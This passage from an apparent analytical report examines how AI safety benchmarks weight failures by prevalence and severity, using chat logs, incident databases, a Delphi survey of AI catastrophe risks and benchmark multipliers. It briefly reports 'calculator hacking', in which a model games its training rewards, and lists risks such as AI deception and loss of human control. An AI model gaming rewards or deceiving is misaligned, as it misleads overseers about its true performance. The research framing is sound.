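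The method's predictions of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way for the model to game its training rewards. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. An evaluator who had used the prediction as a weight would have underweighted the problem by a factor of about 21.

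OpenAI's logs are much larger than WildChat, but Williams and colleagues had to exclude a lot of them. They left out users who don't let the company train on their data, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and Codex, its coding agent. Someone with an embarrassing or criminal request has good reason to use a temporary chat. In the excluded business and coding traffic, a model is more likely to edit files or run programs, so a failure can do damage without anyone reading a harmful answer. Researchers outside OpenAI can apply the method to WildChat, which gave weaker but still useful predictions.

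### When one model has more users

Yu and colleagues also built a small test of how chatbots respond to US teenagers with mental-health problems, which was the source of the exposure figures for gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 in the first section. The test includes severity, and it takes prevalence from a national health survey instead of chat logs. The first step estimates exposure:

E = N × f × π × q

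N is the 5.4 million US teenagers estimated to have used generative AI for mental-health advice, f is an assumed number of conversations per month, π is the platform's share of teenagers and q is the prevalence of the problem. The second step estimates what the team calls the potential-harm burden:

B = E × average of (severity × shortfall)

The average covers the test scenarios for that problem. The shortfall is how far a response scores below full marks on a scale for rating therapists, averaged over five skills, such as building trust with the patient. A language model graded the responses and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

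Severity comes from a clinical questionnaire that rates children's needs from 0 (no need for action) to 3 (a need for immediate action). With the help of experts, the team converted the four levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at level 3 counts as much as ten at level 1. With evenly spaced weights, a level 3 case would count as much as three at level 1.

For suicide attempts that cause an injury, the results were:

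| Model | Platform share | Responses below "good" | Monthly burden | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 59% | 12.5% | 15,900 | 14 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 10% | 9.7% | 7,700 | 7 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3% | 12.5% | 1,200 | 1 |

The burden of OpenAI's model is 14 times that of Anthropic's, although both fall below "good" equally often. Platform share accounts for more than the whole gap, since OpenAI's 59% share is about 20 times Anthropic's 3%. Per conversation, the burden of OpenAI's model was about 30% lower, so its shortfalls must have been smaller or in less severe scenarios. That difference may not mean much with an imperfect grader, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's model gives worse advice.

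Google's figures are also inconsistent. The table lists its platform share as 10%, but the team's published monthly count of inadequate responses for Google's model fits a share of about 23%. If 10% is correct, Google's relative burden should be about 3 instead of 7.

Total burden is the right measure for deciding where to act first. A health agency with time to talk to only one company should probably choose OpenAI, because reducing the shortfalls of OpenAI's model by a tenth would lower the estimated burden by 1,590 a month, more than eliminating all the shortfalls of Anthropic's model.

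A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager needs the burden per conversation, because the total would mislead them. If every teenager who uses ChatGPT switched to Claude, the burden from those teenagers would rise from 15,900 to more than 22,000, by the same estimates. A company's rank by total burden would also improve if it lost customers, and any new product would look safe at release.

Platform share is a proxy for where teenagers have mental-health conversations. It measures how many teenagers use each chatbot, so the calculation assumes that they divide these conversations among chatbots in the same proportions. The health survey measures how many teenagers have a problem, which may differ from how many tell a chatbot about it. The test covers only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the total excludes apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. Yu and colleagues describe the estimates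 as illustrative, not as measures of actual harm.

### Counting reported incidents

Chat logs contain little about people harmed by an AI system they never used, such as a pensioner who loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Incident databases are meant to record such cases. The best known include the AI Incident Database, which takes reports from the public and experts, and the OECD's monitor, which groups news articles about the same event.

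The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the first of these. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are based on an earlier list from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker's team added the other three, which are psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. One incident can count in several categories, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

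The severity ratings are less reliable than their five levels suggest. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on the original ten categories. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched or beat that figure when compared with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion, but 0.31 is low, and the pilot didn't test the three newer categories. Some of the disagreement may be impossible to remove, because reports often leave out how many people were hurt or how badly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes uncertainty about the severity and extent of harm as unavoidable in this work.

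An evaluator could weight each category of failure by its number of reported incidents. This would give fake media a large weight. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, and that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

But incident counts don't fit well into a weighted score. An incident enters the database only after a system has failed or someone has misused it, so multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of incidents counts failure twice. If developers fix a dangerous fault, incidents become rarer and the weight falls, so a later model that brings the fault back would lose few points for it. Weights based on how common a request is in chat logs have less of this problem, since requests appear there whether or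 not the model handles them well.

The counts also depend on who reports incidents, and the tracker's team warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), growing public interest in AI brings in more reports over time, but reporters lose interest in each kind of incident as it becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, so a harm could become more common while its count stays flat. Both databases also sometimes record a series of related events as a single incident, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). That paper still treats the totals as a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

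Some of this can be corrected. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies epidemiologists' methods for disease reports. It divides the number of incidents by estimated use of the technology, adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate real increases from bursts of publicity. The first correction turns a total into a rate, which has the same advantages and drawbacks as the burden per conversation in the teenage test. None of the three corrections can detect a type of harm that nobody reports.

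Slow harms are the most likely to be missing from incident records. The tracker's team says it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because it rates incidents individually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar gap in three databases' records of 1,331 incidents involving children. The records overrepresent sudden, alarming events that lead to news stories or lawsuits, and undercount dependence on chatbots, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems. None of the records contains a child's own account.

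Chat logs can pick up some of what incident records miss. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week, the same share as show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A suicide can lead to a lawsuit and news coverage, but years of growing dependence may never produce a reportable event. Weighting by incidents would therefore make suicide risk look much larger than emotional dependence, while weighting by users would make them equal. Neither method measures how much harm each problem does.

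### Ranking harms by who suffers them

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) scores each category of harm by the groups of people it affects rather than by its number of incidents. The data are 816 annotations that experts made in spring 2024 on incidents from AIAAC, a public repository of AI controversies. Each annotation links a category of harm, such as physical or reputational, to an affected group.

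Calculating the scores requires first ranking the groups by how serious it is when AI harms them. Vei and colleagues rank them, from least to most serious: artists and content creators, subjects (a separate group in the repository's scheme), businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the public sector, and the general public. They call this order illustrative and invite others to replace it.

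They define the score as the area under a curve, but with nine groups it reduces to:

score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

A category would score 0.06 if it harmed only artists and 0.94 if it harmed only the general public. Political and economic harms came first with 0.85, an average rank of just over 8. Physical and psychological harms scored 0.73, autonomy 0.53, and financial and business harms 0.51. The paper concludes that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

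Vei and colleagues' score averages ranks, so it treats every step between levels as equal. Moving from artists to subjects adds as much as moving from government to the general public, even though Vei and colleagues stress that the score needs only an ordinal scale, with no assumption about the distance between levels. They also describe the score as a measure of how concentrated severe harm is, but a category that harmed only artists would be as concentrated as possible and still get the lowest score. The score ignores how badly people were hurt, so an incident in which an AI system kills a user counts the same as one in which it bruises a user.

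Vei and colleagues tested how much the results depend on their choices. They randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the order one, two or five times, and the category rankings before and after had correlations of at least 0.97. They then deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the categories at the top and bottom stayed there. They take this as evidence that the priorities come from the data and not from the order they chose.

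But swapping neighbours is a mild test, because the new order is still close to the old one. The team's other test allowed any order of the groups, and the score for political and economic harms then ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The illustrative order gives 0.85, near the top of that range. The score for financial and business harms varied least, from 0.35 to 0.67. Reversing the order would change every score to one minus its old value, so political harms would move from first place to last and financial harms from last to first.

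Nobody is likely to defend the reversed order, but someone might reasonably change the original by ranking vulnerable groups, such as children or disabled people, above government and the general public. This would probably narrow the gap between physical and political harms, because vulnerable groups are the most frequent victims of physical harm in the data, with 22 annotations compared with 14 for users. The incident records show who was harmed, but the right ranking can't be derived from them. Vei and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the method, and suggest asking experts or the people affected.

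## Asking experts which AI risks are worst

Incident records cover only past events, and they don't show whether a stolen election is worse than a chemical leak. Risk analysts often ask experts for help with both problems, a practice called expert elicitation. The question can be narrow, as when physicians rate the harm in a chatbot's medical advice, or as broad as which AI risks are worst.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks are worst. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the others, and the later rounds let experts who misread a definition correct their ratings.

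### Three rounds and 100 points

The team took its 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from 74 earlier lists. Panellists rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds. In the last round, the feedback on severity began with a language model's summary of the panel's comments, followed by the comments themselves. One panellist quoted a line from the summary and argued against it.

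For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophic harm by September 2030. They did this once for a world that carries on as it is ("business as usual") and once for a world that makes cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations"). The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, democracy and the environment. The levels for physical harm and financial loss were:

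| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

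Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average probability of catastrophe. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
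| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to AI systems having abilities such as deception or weapons design, whoever uses them. "Weapons and cyberattacks" refers to people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

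The percentages are averages of the experts' probabilities. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the results, incorrectly labels them as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". A panel in which everyone thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance would produce the same average as one in which a fifth of the members are certain of it and the rest rule it out. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about what probability to give the catastrophic level. The intervals show how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether the experts are right.

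### What the mean severity hides

The five risks with the highest mean severity are practically tied, with 0.05 of a point between first and fifth, but their probabilities of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. An evaluator who weighted risks by mean severity would give false information 99% as much weight as dangerous capabilities, but 60% as much if they weighted by probability of catastrophe instead.

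The mean loses this difference because the five levels form an ordinal scale, and averaging the level numbers treats every step as equal, as Vei and colleagues' score does. Consider two hypothetical risks. The first is certain to cause substantial harm, so its mean is 3. The second has a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 10% chance of negligible harm:

0.10 × 5 + 0.80 × 3 + 0.10 × 1 = 3

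If the harm is deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people. The second has a one in ten chance of killing more than a million, which comes to at least 100,000 expected deaths. The second is therefore at least a thousand times worse by expected deaths, even though the two risks have the same mean score.

Each step from level 1 to level 4 raises the financial upper limit a hundredfold. Averaging the level numbers is therefore close to averaging logarithms, and it shrinks large differences just as taking logarithms shrank the gap between a television season and an ordinary Wikipedia article. The average may work as a compact summary of opinion, but it is a poor estimate of expected harm.

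The bottom of the scale also brings the means closer together. The levels measure worldwide harm over five years, and very few AI risks will cost the world less than $10,000 in that time. One panellist noted that a single lawyer who files a brief with invented cases could cost that much. Another calculated that 200 graphic designers each losing a $50,000 salary for a year would put unemployment at the "substantial" level. If hardly anything can score 1 or 2, most of the panel's points have to go to the top three levels.

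Saeri and colleagues publish the probabilities of catastrophe alongside mean severity, so readers can choose which to use. The choice changes which risks are in the top five, as well as their order. The paper's figures for the effect of mitigations imply a probability of about 17% for AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and about 14% for governance failure. Both are higher than the 12.8% for false information, but neither is in the top five by mean severity. The headline of Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is therefore wrong, because the article lists the top five by mean severity.

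The order changes again under pragmatic mitigations. Dangerous capabilities drops to 12%, as does weapons and cyberattacks, which puts both level with environmental harm. Competitive dynamics drops to 7%. An evaluator who took weights from this scenario would rank environmental harm joint first, based on the answers of 34 people. The team deliberately kept its description of the mitigations short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

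### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk can reach the catastrophic level through any of the ten kinds of harm, and harms at that level may not be equally bad. The scale puts $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, which would imply $100,000 per death if treated as an exchange rate. It also puts "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, on that level. Saeri and colleagues suggest that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths. They also acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial losses because money is easy to count.

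Axios opens its article by reporting a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". Readers who stop at that sentence will miss the full definition further down, which also includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

The team originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Six experts who tried out the survey before the main study thought this was too low compared with the other kinds of harm. Cybercrime, for example, already costs more than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. One panellist asked where to put losses between the two figures. The team decided against adding a sixth level because they thought it would make the survey harder without adding much precision.

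Even the higher threshold may be easy to reach. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud all treat $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, as catastrophic. On that reading, the survey's term "catastrophe" can cover both fraud continuing at roughly its present rate and an unprecedented attack with biological weapons.

Another panellist noted that a million software engineers losing $100,000 each would also add up to $100 billion, even if AI left society as a whole much richer. The scale counts losses without subtracting gains. Some experts were also unsure whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. One expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Whether the formula harms these patients depends partly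 on whether they would otherwise have had a better test or none.

Saeri and colleagues argue that any scale covering 24 risks will be somewhat imprecise, and that agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study. They call the 10% line a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. But they also write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing guidelines for dams. That comparison is valid only if 10% is a reasonable estimate of the real probability, and they say their figures summarize what experts believe.

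The 18 risks above the line overlap, so they don't add up to near-certain disaster. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining them this way because of the overlap.

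### Concern and severity

The survey also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. If they had chosen at random, no risk would have been chosen by much more than 12.5% of them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Next were power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of consensus reality (21.6%).

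Some risks ranked much higher on this question than on severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own field because those risks were salient, or may have cared about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

The comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert set aside risks that seemed likely to be fixed soon, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance, which they thought grows unnoticed and becomes very hard to reverse. Another chose the loss of human control over decisions, partly because they expected people to neglect it. It makes sense to work on a problem that is neglected or hard to reverse, but the survey asked for severity over only five years. The list of concerns might be more useful for deciding where more testing would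 help, while the severity ratings are better for estimating harm by 2030.

The way the team divided up the risks also distorts the list of concerns. Problems with information appear under three headings: false information, disinformation and loss of consensus reality. Someone worried about all three would have to use every pick on them. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share one heading, so an evaluator can't use the study to weight help with hacking differently from help with a pathogen. The team kept the broad categories because the survey was already long.

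### Who was on the panel

Experts could take part if they had at least two years of relevant work, such as at an AI lab, at a safety organisation or in a university post focused on AI risk, or if they had made at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the analysis.

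The panel was 68% male, and 79% of the members whose region the study lists came from Europe or North America. Three came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Saeri and colleagues say that a male majority is common in AI and that respondents to some surveys of the field are 90% male. They also say they tried to recruit a diverse panel but didn't get a perfectly representative one. A panel can be typical of the field without representing the people AI might harm, who may disagree among themselves about which risks are worst.

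Self-selection probably had more effect on the overall level of worry. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own specialism. The entry rules may strengthen this effect, because someone who looked into AI risk, decided it was overblown and moved on to other work might not qualify. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. That could be because learning about the risks makes people worry or because worried people go and learn about them, and surveying only specialists can't show which.

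The 24 risks include the welfare of AI systems, but the ten kinds of harm don't cover harm to AI systems or animals, so the team told experts to adapt the human rights part of the scale. Many found this difficult. The team left the results for this risk out of its charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that the subject is unimportant. One panellist thought it more than 99.999% likely that there was nothing to worry about, but that the remaining possibility could involve far more suffering than all factory farming to date. Averaged on a five-level scale, that opinion gives a score barely above 1, the lowest possible.

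### Why forecasters give lower numbers

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high.

Much of that gap may come from how each defines a catastrophe. The tournament they use as an example counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while their definition requires a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm. Both estimates could be right. If there is a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe under their definition, and one in 60 such catastrophes kills 800 million people, the chance of the larger disaster is about 0.36%.

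Estimates also depend on who is asked. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses 0.38% for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The tournament included both superforecasters and subject experts, which probably explains why the two figures differ so much.

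Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, meaning that events they call 10% likely may not happen 10% of the time. They chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They add that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a question on Metaculus.

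*Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance that an AI malfunction would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. This question only loosely matches the Delphi study's. Its death threshold is a thousandth as high, its financial threshold is twice as high, and it excludes deliberate misuse. A forecaster could accept the 25% and still think a million deaths extremely unlikely. The similarity between the two estimates is therefore better evidence about large financial losses than about mass death.

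The method of averaging can also change the result by a factor of almost two. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published six members' estimates for AI in a list of possible precursors to existential risk: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Its combined figure of 9.7% matches the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates more influence. The ordinary average is 17.3%. Saeri and colleagues report ordinary averages, so a few very worried experts can raise those averages considerably.

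Superforecasters don't have a clearly better record than experts on the questions settled so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters may have done worse on AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on benchmarks. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters kept guessing too low.

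Neither result shows who is right about catastrophes. Someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a more capable model will kill anyone. Asking both groups the same question with the same threshold would be a fairer comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does this. It asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public about smaller disasters and about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

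### From ratings to benchmarks

The Delphi results would be hard to use directly as importance weights in a benchmark. Competitive dynamics and governance failure concern how companies and governments behave, so testing a model can't measure them. For risks that can be tested in a model, the probability of catastrophe already reflects how likely failures are. Multiplying it by a failure rate would count that likelihood twice, much as weighting by reported incidents does. An evaluator needs to know how bad the consequences would be if the model failed, which the survey didn't measure separately.

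A ranking published in 2025 did aim to guide benchmark builders. A small group of researchers asked which AI risks most needed new benchmarks. They started from probabilities and severities that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, had estimated for a typical case of each risk. They then scored how well existing tests covered the risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated:

need = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

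Some of the results were:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online echo chambers | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 16 | 3 | 112 |
| Gradual loss of human control | 60% | 50 | 30 | 7 | 90 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |
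| Suffering on a massive scale | 5% | 200 | 10 | 6 | 40 |

Echo chambers rank first, with five times the score of weapons of mass destruction. The two have the same expected severity, and the whole difference comes from how well existing benchmarks cover them. The group gave weapons an 8 for coverage based on a single benchmark, WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making them. With a 3 instead, weapons would score 157.5 and move up to second place. The group calls its judgements of existing benchmarks subjective.

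The severities have no unit and are surprisingly close together. Easier access to weapons of mass destruction is rated only three times as bad as echo chambers. If it were rated 30 times as bad, its need score would be 450, twice that of echo chambers, even with the high coverage score. Rating a typical case also leaves out the worst cases, which may account for most of the expected harm from such weapons.

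Oddly, concentration of power ranks second because the table marks it as "unassessable" by existing benchmarks. The table therefore gives it a coverage of 0 and multiplies its expected severity by the full 10. As a remedy, the group suggests counting the companies behind the best-performing models. That count might be worth tracking, but it measures the industry and wouldn't show whether a particular model is safe.

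Still, the formula accounts for how much testing already exists, which Saeri and colleagues' severity ratings don't. It also lets a rare disaster count as much as a common problem. Massive suffering, with a 5% probability and a severity of 200, has the same expected severity as mass unemployment, with a 50% probability and a severity of 20. On the Delphi study's five-level scale, a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of negligible harm would average 1.2, well below the 2 for a risk certain to cause moderate injuries but no deaths.

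## Severity multipliers inside a benchmark score

The Delphi panel rated risks in words such as "minor" and "catastrophic", and its average scores treated every step between the words as equal. Benchmark builders who grade severity must likewise choose a number for each word before they can add up failures. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those 36 justify the levels in a principled way, for example with earlier research, an industry standard or an AI company's usage policy. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

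### From words to numbers

The simplest method is to number the severity levels in order and add up the numbers. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) does this for machine translation errors. A slight change of wording that doesn't affect the meaning carries a 1-point penalty, and a distortion that makes the translation unfaithful carries a 4-point penalty, so four harmless changes count as much as one serious distortion.

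*LQM* (2026), another method of scoring translations, counts a minor error as 1, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 25. It divides the total by the number of words and subtracts the result from a perfect score, with a minimum score of zero. In a sentence of 25 words or fewer, one critical error brings the score to zero, and a second can't lower it further.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, a test of bias in language models, use a much flatter scale of 1, 2 and 3. The table compares these scales with two others, leaving out any level with a weight of zero:

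| Scale | Weights, mildest to worst | Mildest failures that equal one of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Mekky and colleagues, bias | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, translation | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Yu and colleagues, teenage mental health | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 10 |
| *First, do NOHARM*, medical advice | 1, 8, 24 | 24 |
| *LQM*, translation | 1, 5, 25 | 25 |

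The two translation scales differ by a factor of six, although both deal with the same kind of failure.

A severity score can also measure how hard an error is to notice, rather than its consequences. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) grades the mistakes that software makes when it reads text from images, in five equal steps from 0 to 1. The top level is for an error that "reads perfectly, is false" and gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong. A wrong digit in a page number could therefore get the same grade as a wrong digit in a drug dose.

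### Choosing multipliers for a stable ranking

*First, do NOHARM* tests medical advice on 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9, with 4,249 actions across all cases. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stand for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertainty. The benchmark gives mild harm a weight of 1, moderate harm 8, severe harm 24, and uncertain actions one third.

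The weights affect both recall and precision. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that a model recommends. Precision is the weighted share of its recommendations that the doctors considered appropriate, counting only recommendations that match an action on the list. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

Suppose a case has eight appropriate actions, and omitting them could cause severe harm for one, moderate harm for two and mild harm for five. Their weights add up to 45. A model that misses only the severe one has a recall of 21/45, or 47%, while a model that misses only the five mild ones has a recall of 40/45, or 89%. With equal weights, the first model would get 88% and the second 38%.

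The team chose the weights 1:8:24 by testing how stable the model rankings were, not by asking doctors how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. They tried a grid of possible weights, ranked the models under each set and checked how much the ranking changed between neighbouring sets. They then chose the lowest weights for which the correlation between neighbouring rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, reached 0.95. At that level, about one pair of models in 40 changes order.

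A leaderboard needs a ranking that doesn't change with every small adjustment to the weights, but a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights match the harm. Weights of 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 would probably give a very stable ranking, because severe harms would decide nearly every comparison. If the grid had equal steps, large weights would also look more stable, because going from 2 to 3 raises a weight by 50%, while going from 24 to 25 raises it by only about 4%.

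The doctors also agreed less on severity than the headline figure suggests. The paper reports 95.5% agreement on which actions were appropriate or inappropriate, but it counts any three ratings within two points of one another as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm and carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. Under a stricter standard, which allows one doctor to differ from the other two by a single point, agreement was 84%.

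An action is classed as severe, and gets the heaviest weight, only if all three doctors rated it severe. Otherwise it drops a level. One lower rating can therefore cut an action's weight from 24 to 8, a bigger change than most people would argue for making to the multipliers themselves. This rule protects the score from a single alarmed rater, but it may undercount harms that only one specialist recognizes as severe.

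Readers who distrust the multipliers can use a simpler result from the same paper, the share of cases in which a model's advice could lead to severe harm. This share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. An imaginary adviser who never recommended anything would have had a rate of 37%, because leaving out a needed action can also harm a patient.

### When weights change a score

A multiplier of 24 looks as if it must transform a score, but it may have no effect. Let w be the weight of a test item, and let e be 1 if the model fails the item and 0 if it passes. The weighted failure rate is the mean of w × e divided by the mean of w. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It follows that:

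weighted rate − plain rate = covariance(w, e) / mean(w)

For example, suppose a test has 50 items with a weight of 1 and 50 with a weight of 3, and a model fails ten of them. If five failures fall in each half, the covariance between weight and failure is zero, and the weighted and unweighted failure rates are both 10%. If all ten fall in the heavy half, the covariance is 0.1. Dividing that by the mean weight of 2 gives 0.05, so the weighted rate is five points higher, at 15%. If all ten fall in the light half, the weighted rate is 5%.

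Weights change a model's score only if the model fails more or less often on the heavily weighted items than on the others. When a model fails at the same rate at every severity level, weights of 3:2:1 and 24:8:1 both give the unweighted failure rate.

Weighting can change a ranking only if the models' covariances differ. If two models do worse on severe items to the same extent, weighting raises their failure rates equally and the gap between them stays the same. Models A and B in the first section could change places because A failed mostly on mild items and B failed slightly more on severe ones.

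*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) measured the effect of severity weights on an AI system that answers questions about UK building rules. Each of the benchmark's 150 questions has a weight of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance or 1 for general matters. Over 97 runs, the weighted error rate averaged half a percentage point above the unweighted rate, a relative increase of about 4%. The largest possible relative increase was about 17%.

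That limit comes from the mix of questions. The weighted rate is highest when every error falls on a question with a weight of 3. The weights add up to 386, a mean of 2.57 per question, so the weighted rate can be at most 3/2.57, or 1.17, times the plain one. At least 86 of the 150 questions must have the top weight for the total to reach 386, so errors can't be much more concentrated in that category than the questions are. The limit applies only to increases. If every error had fallen on a question with a weight of 1, the weighted rate would have been 61% lower than the plain one.

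The 4% may not be a real effect. He calculated a margin of uncertainty for 95 of the runs, and in 87 of them it included zero. The weights were also unreliable. A second, blind rating gave the same weight to only 91 of the 150 questions, and the agreement was 0.226 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the weights are partly arbitrary, a real tendency to fail on dangerous questions could go undetected.

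### Testing a ranking over a range of weights

Mekky and colleagues tested eight models on 12 datasets for signs of bias, such as changing a hiring decision when a CV mentions the applicant's gender. They gave medicine, law, recruitment and mental health a weight of 3; education, recommendations and translation a weight of 2; and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. They based the weights on whether the harm can be undone, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it happens. They accept that a hospital and a school might reasonably choose different weights.

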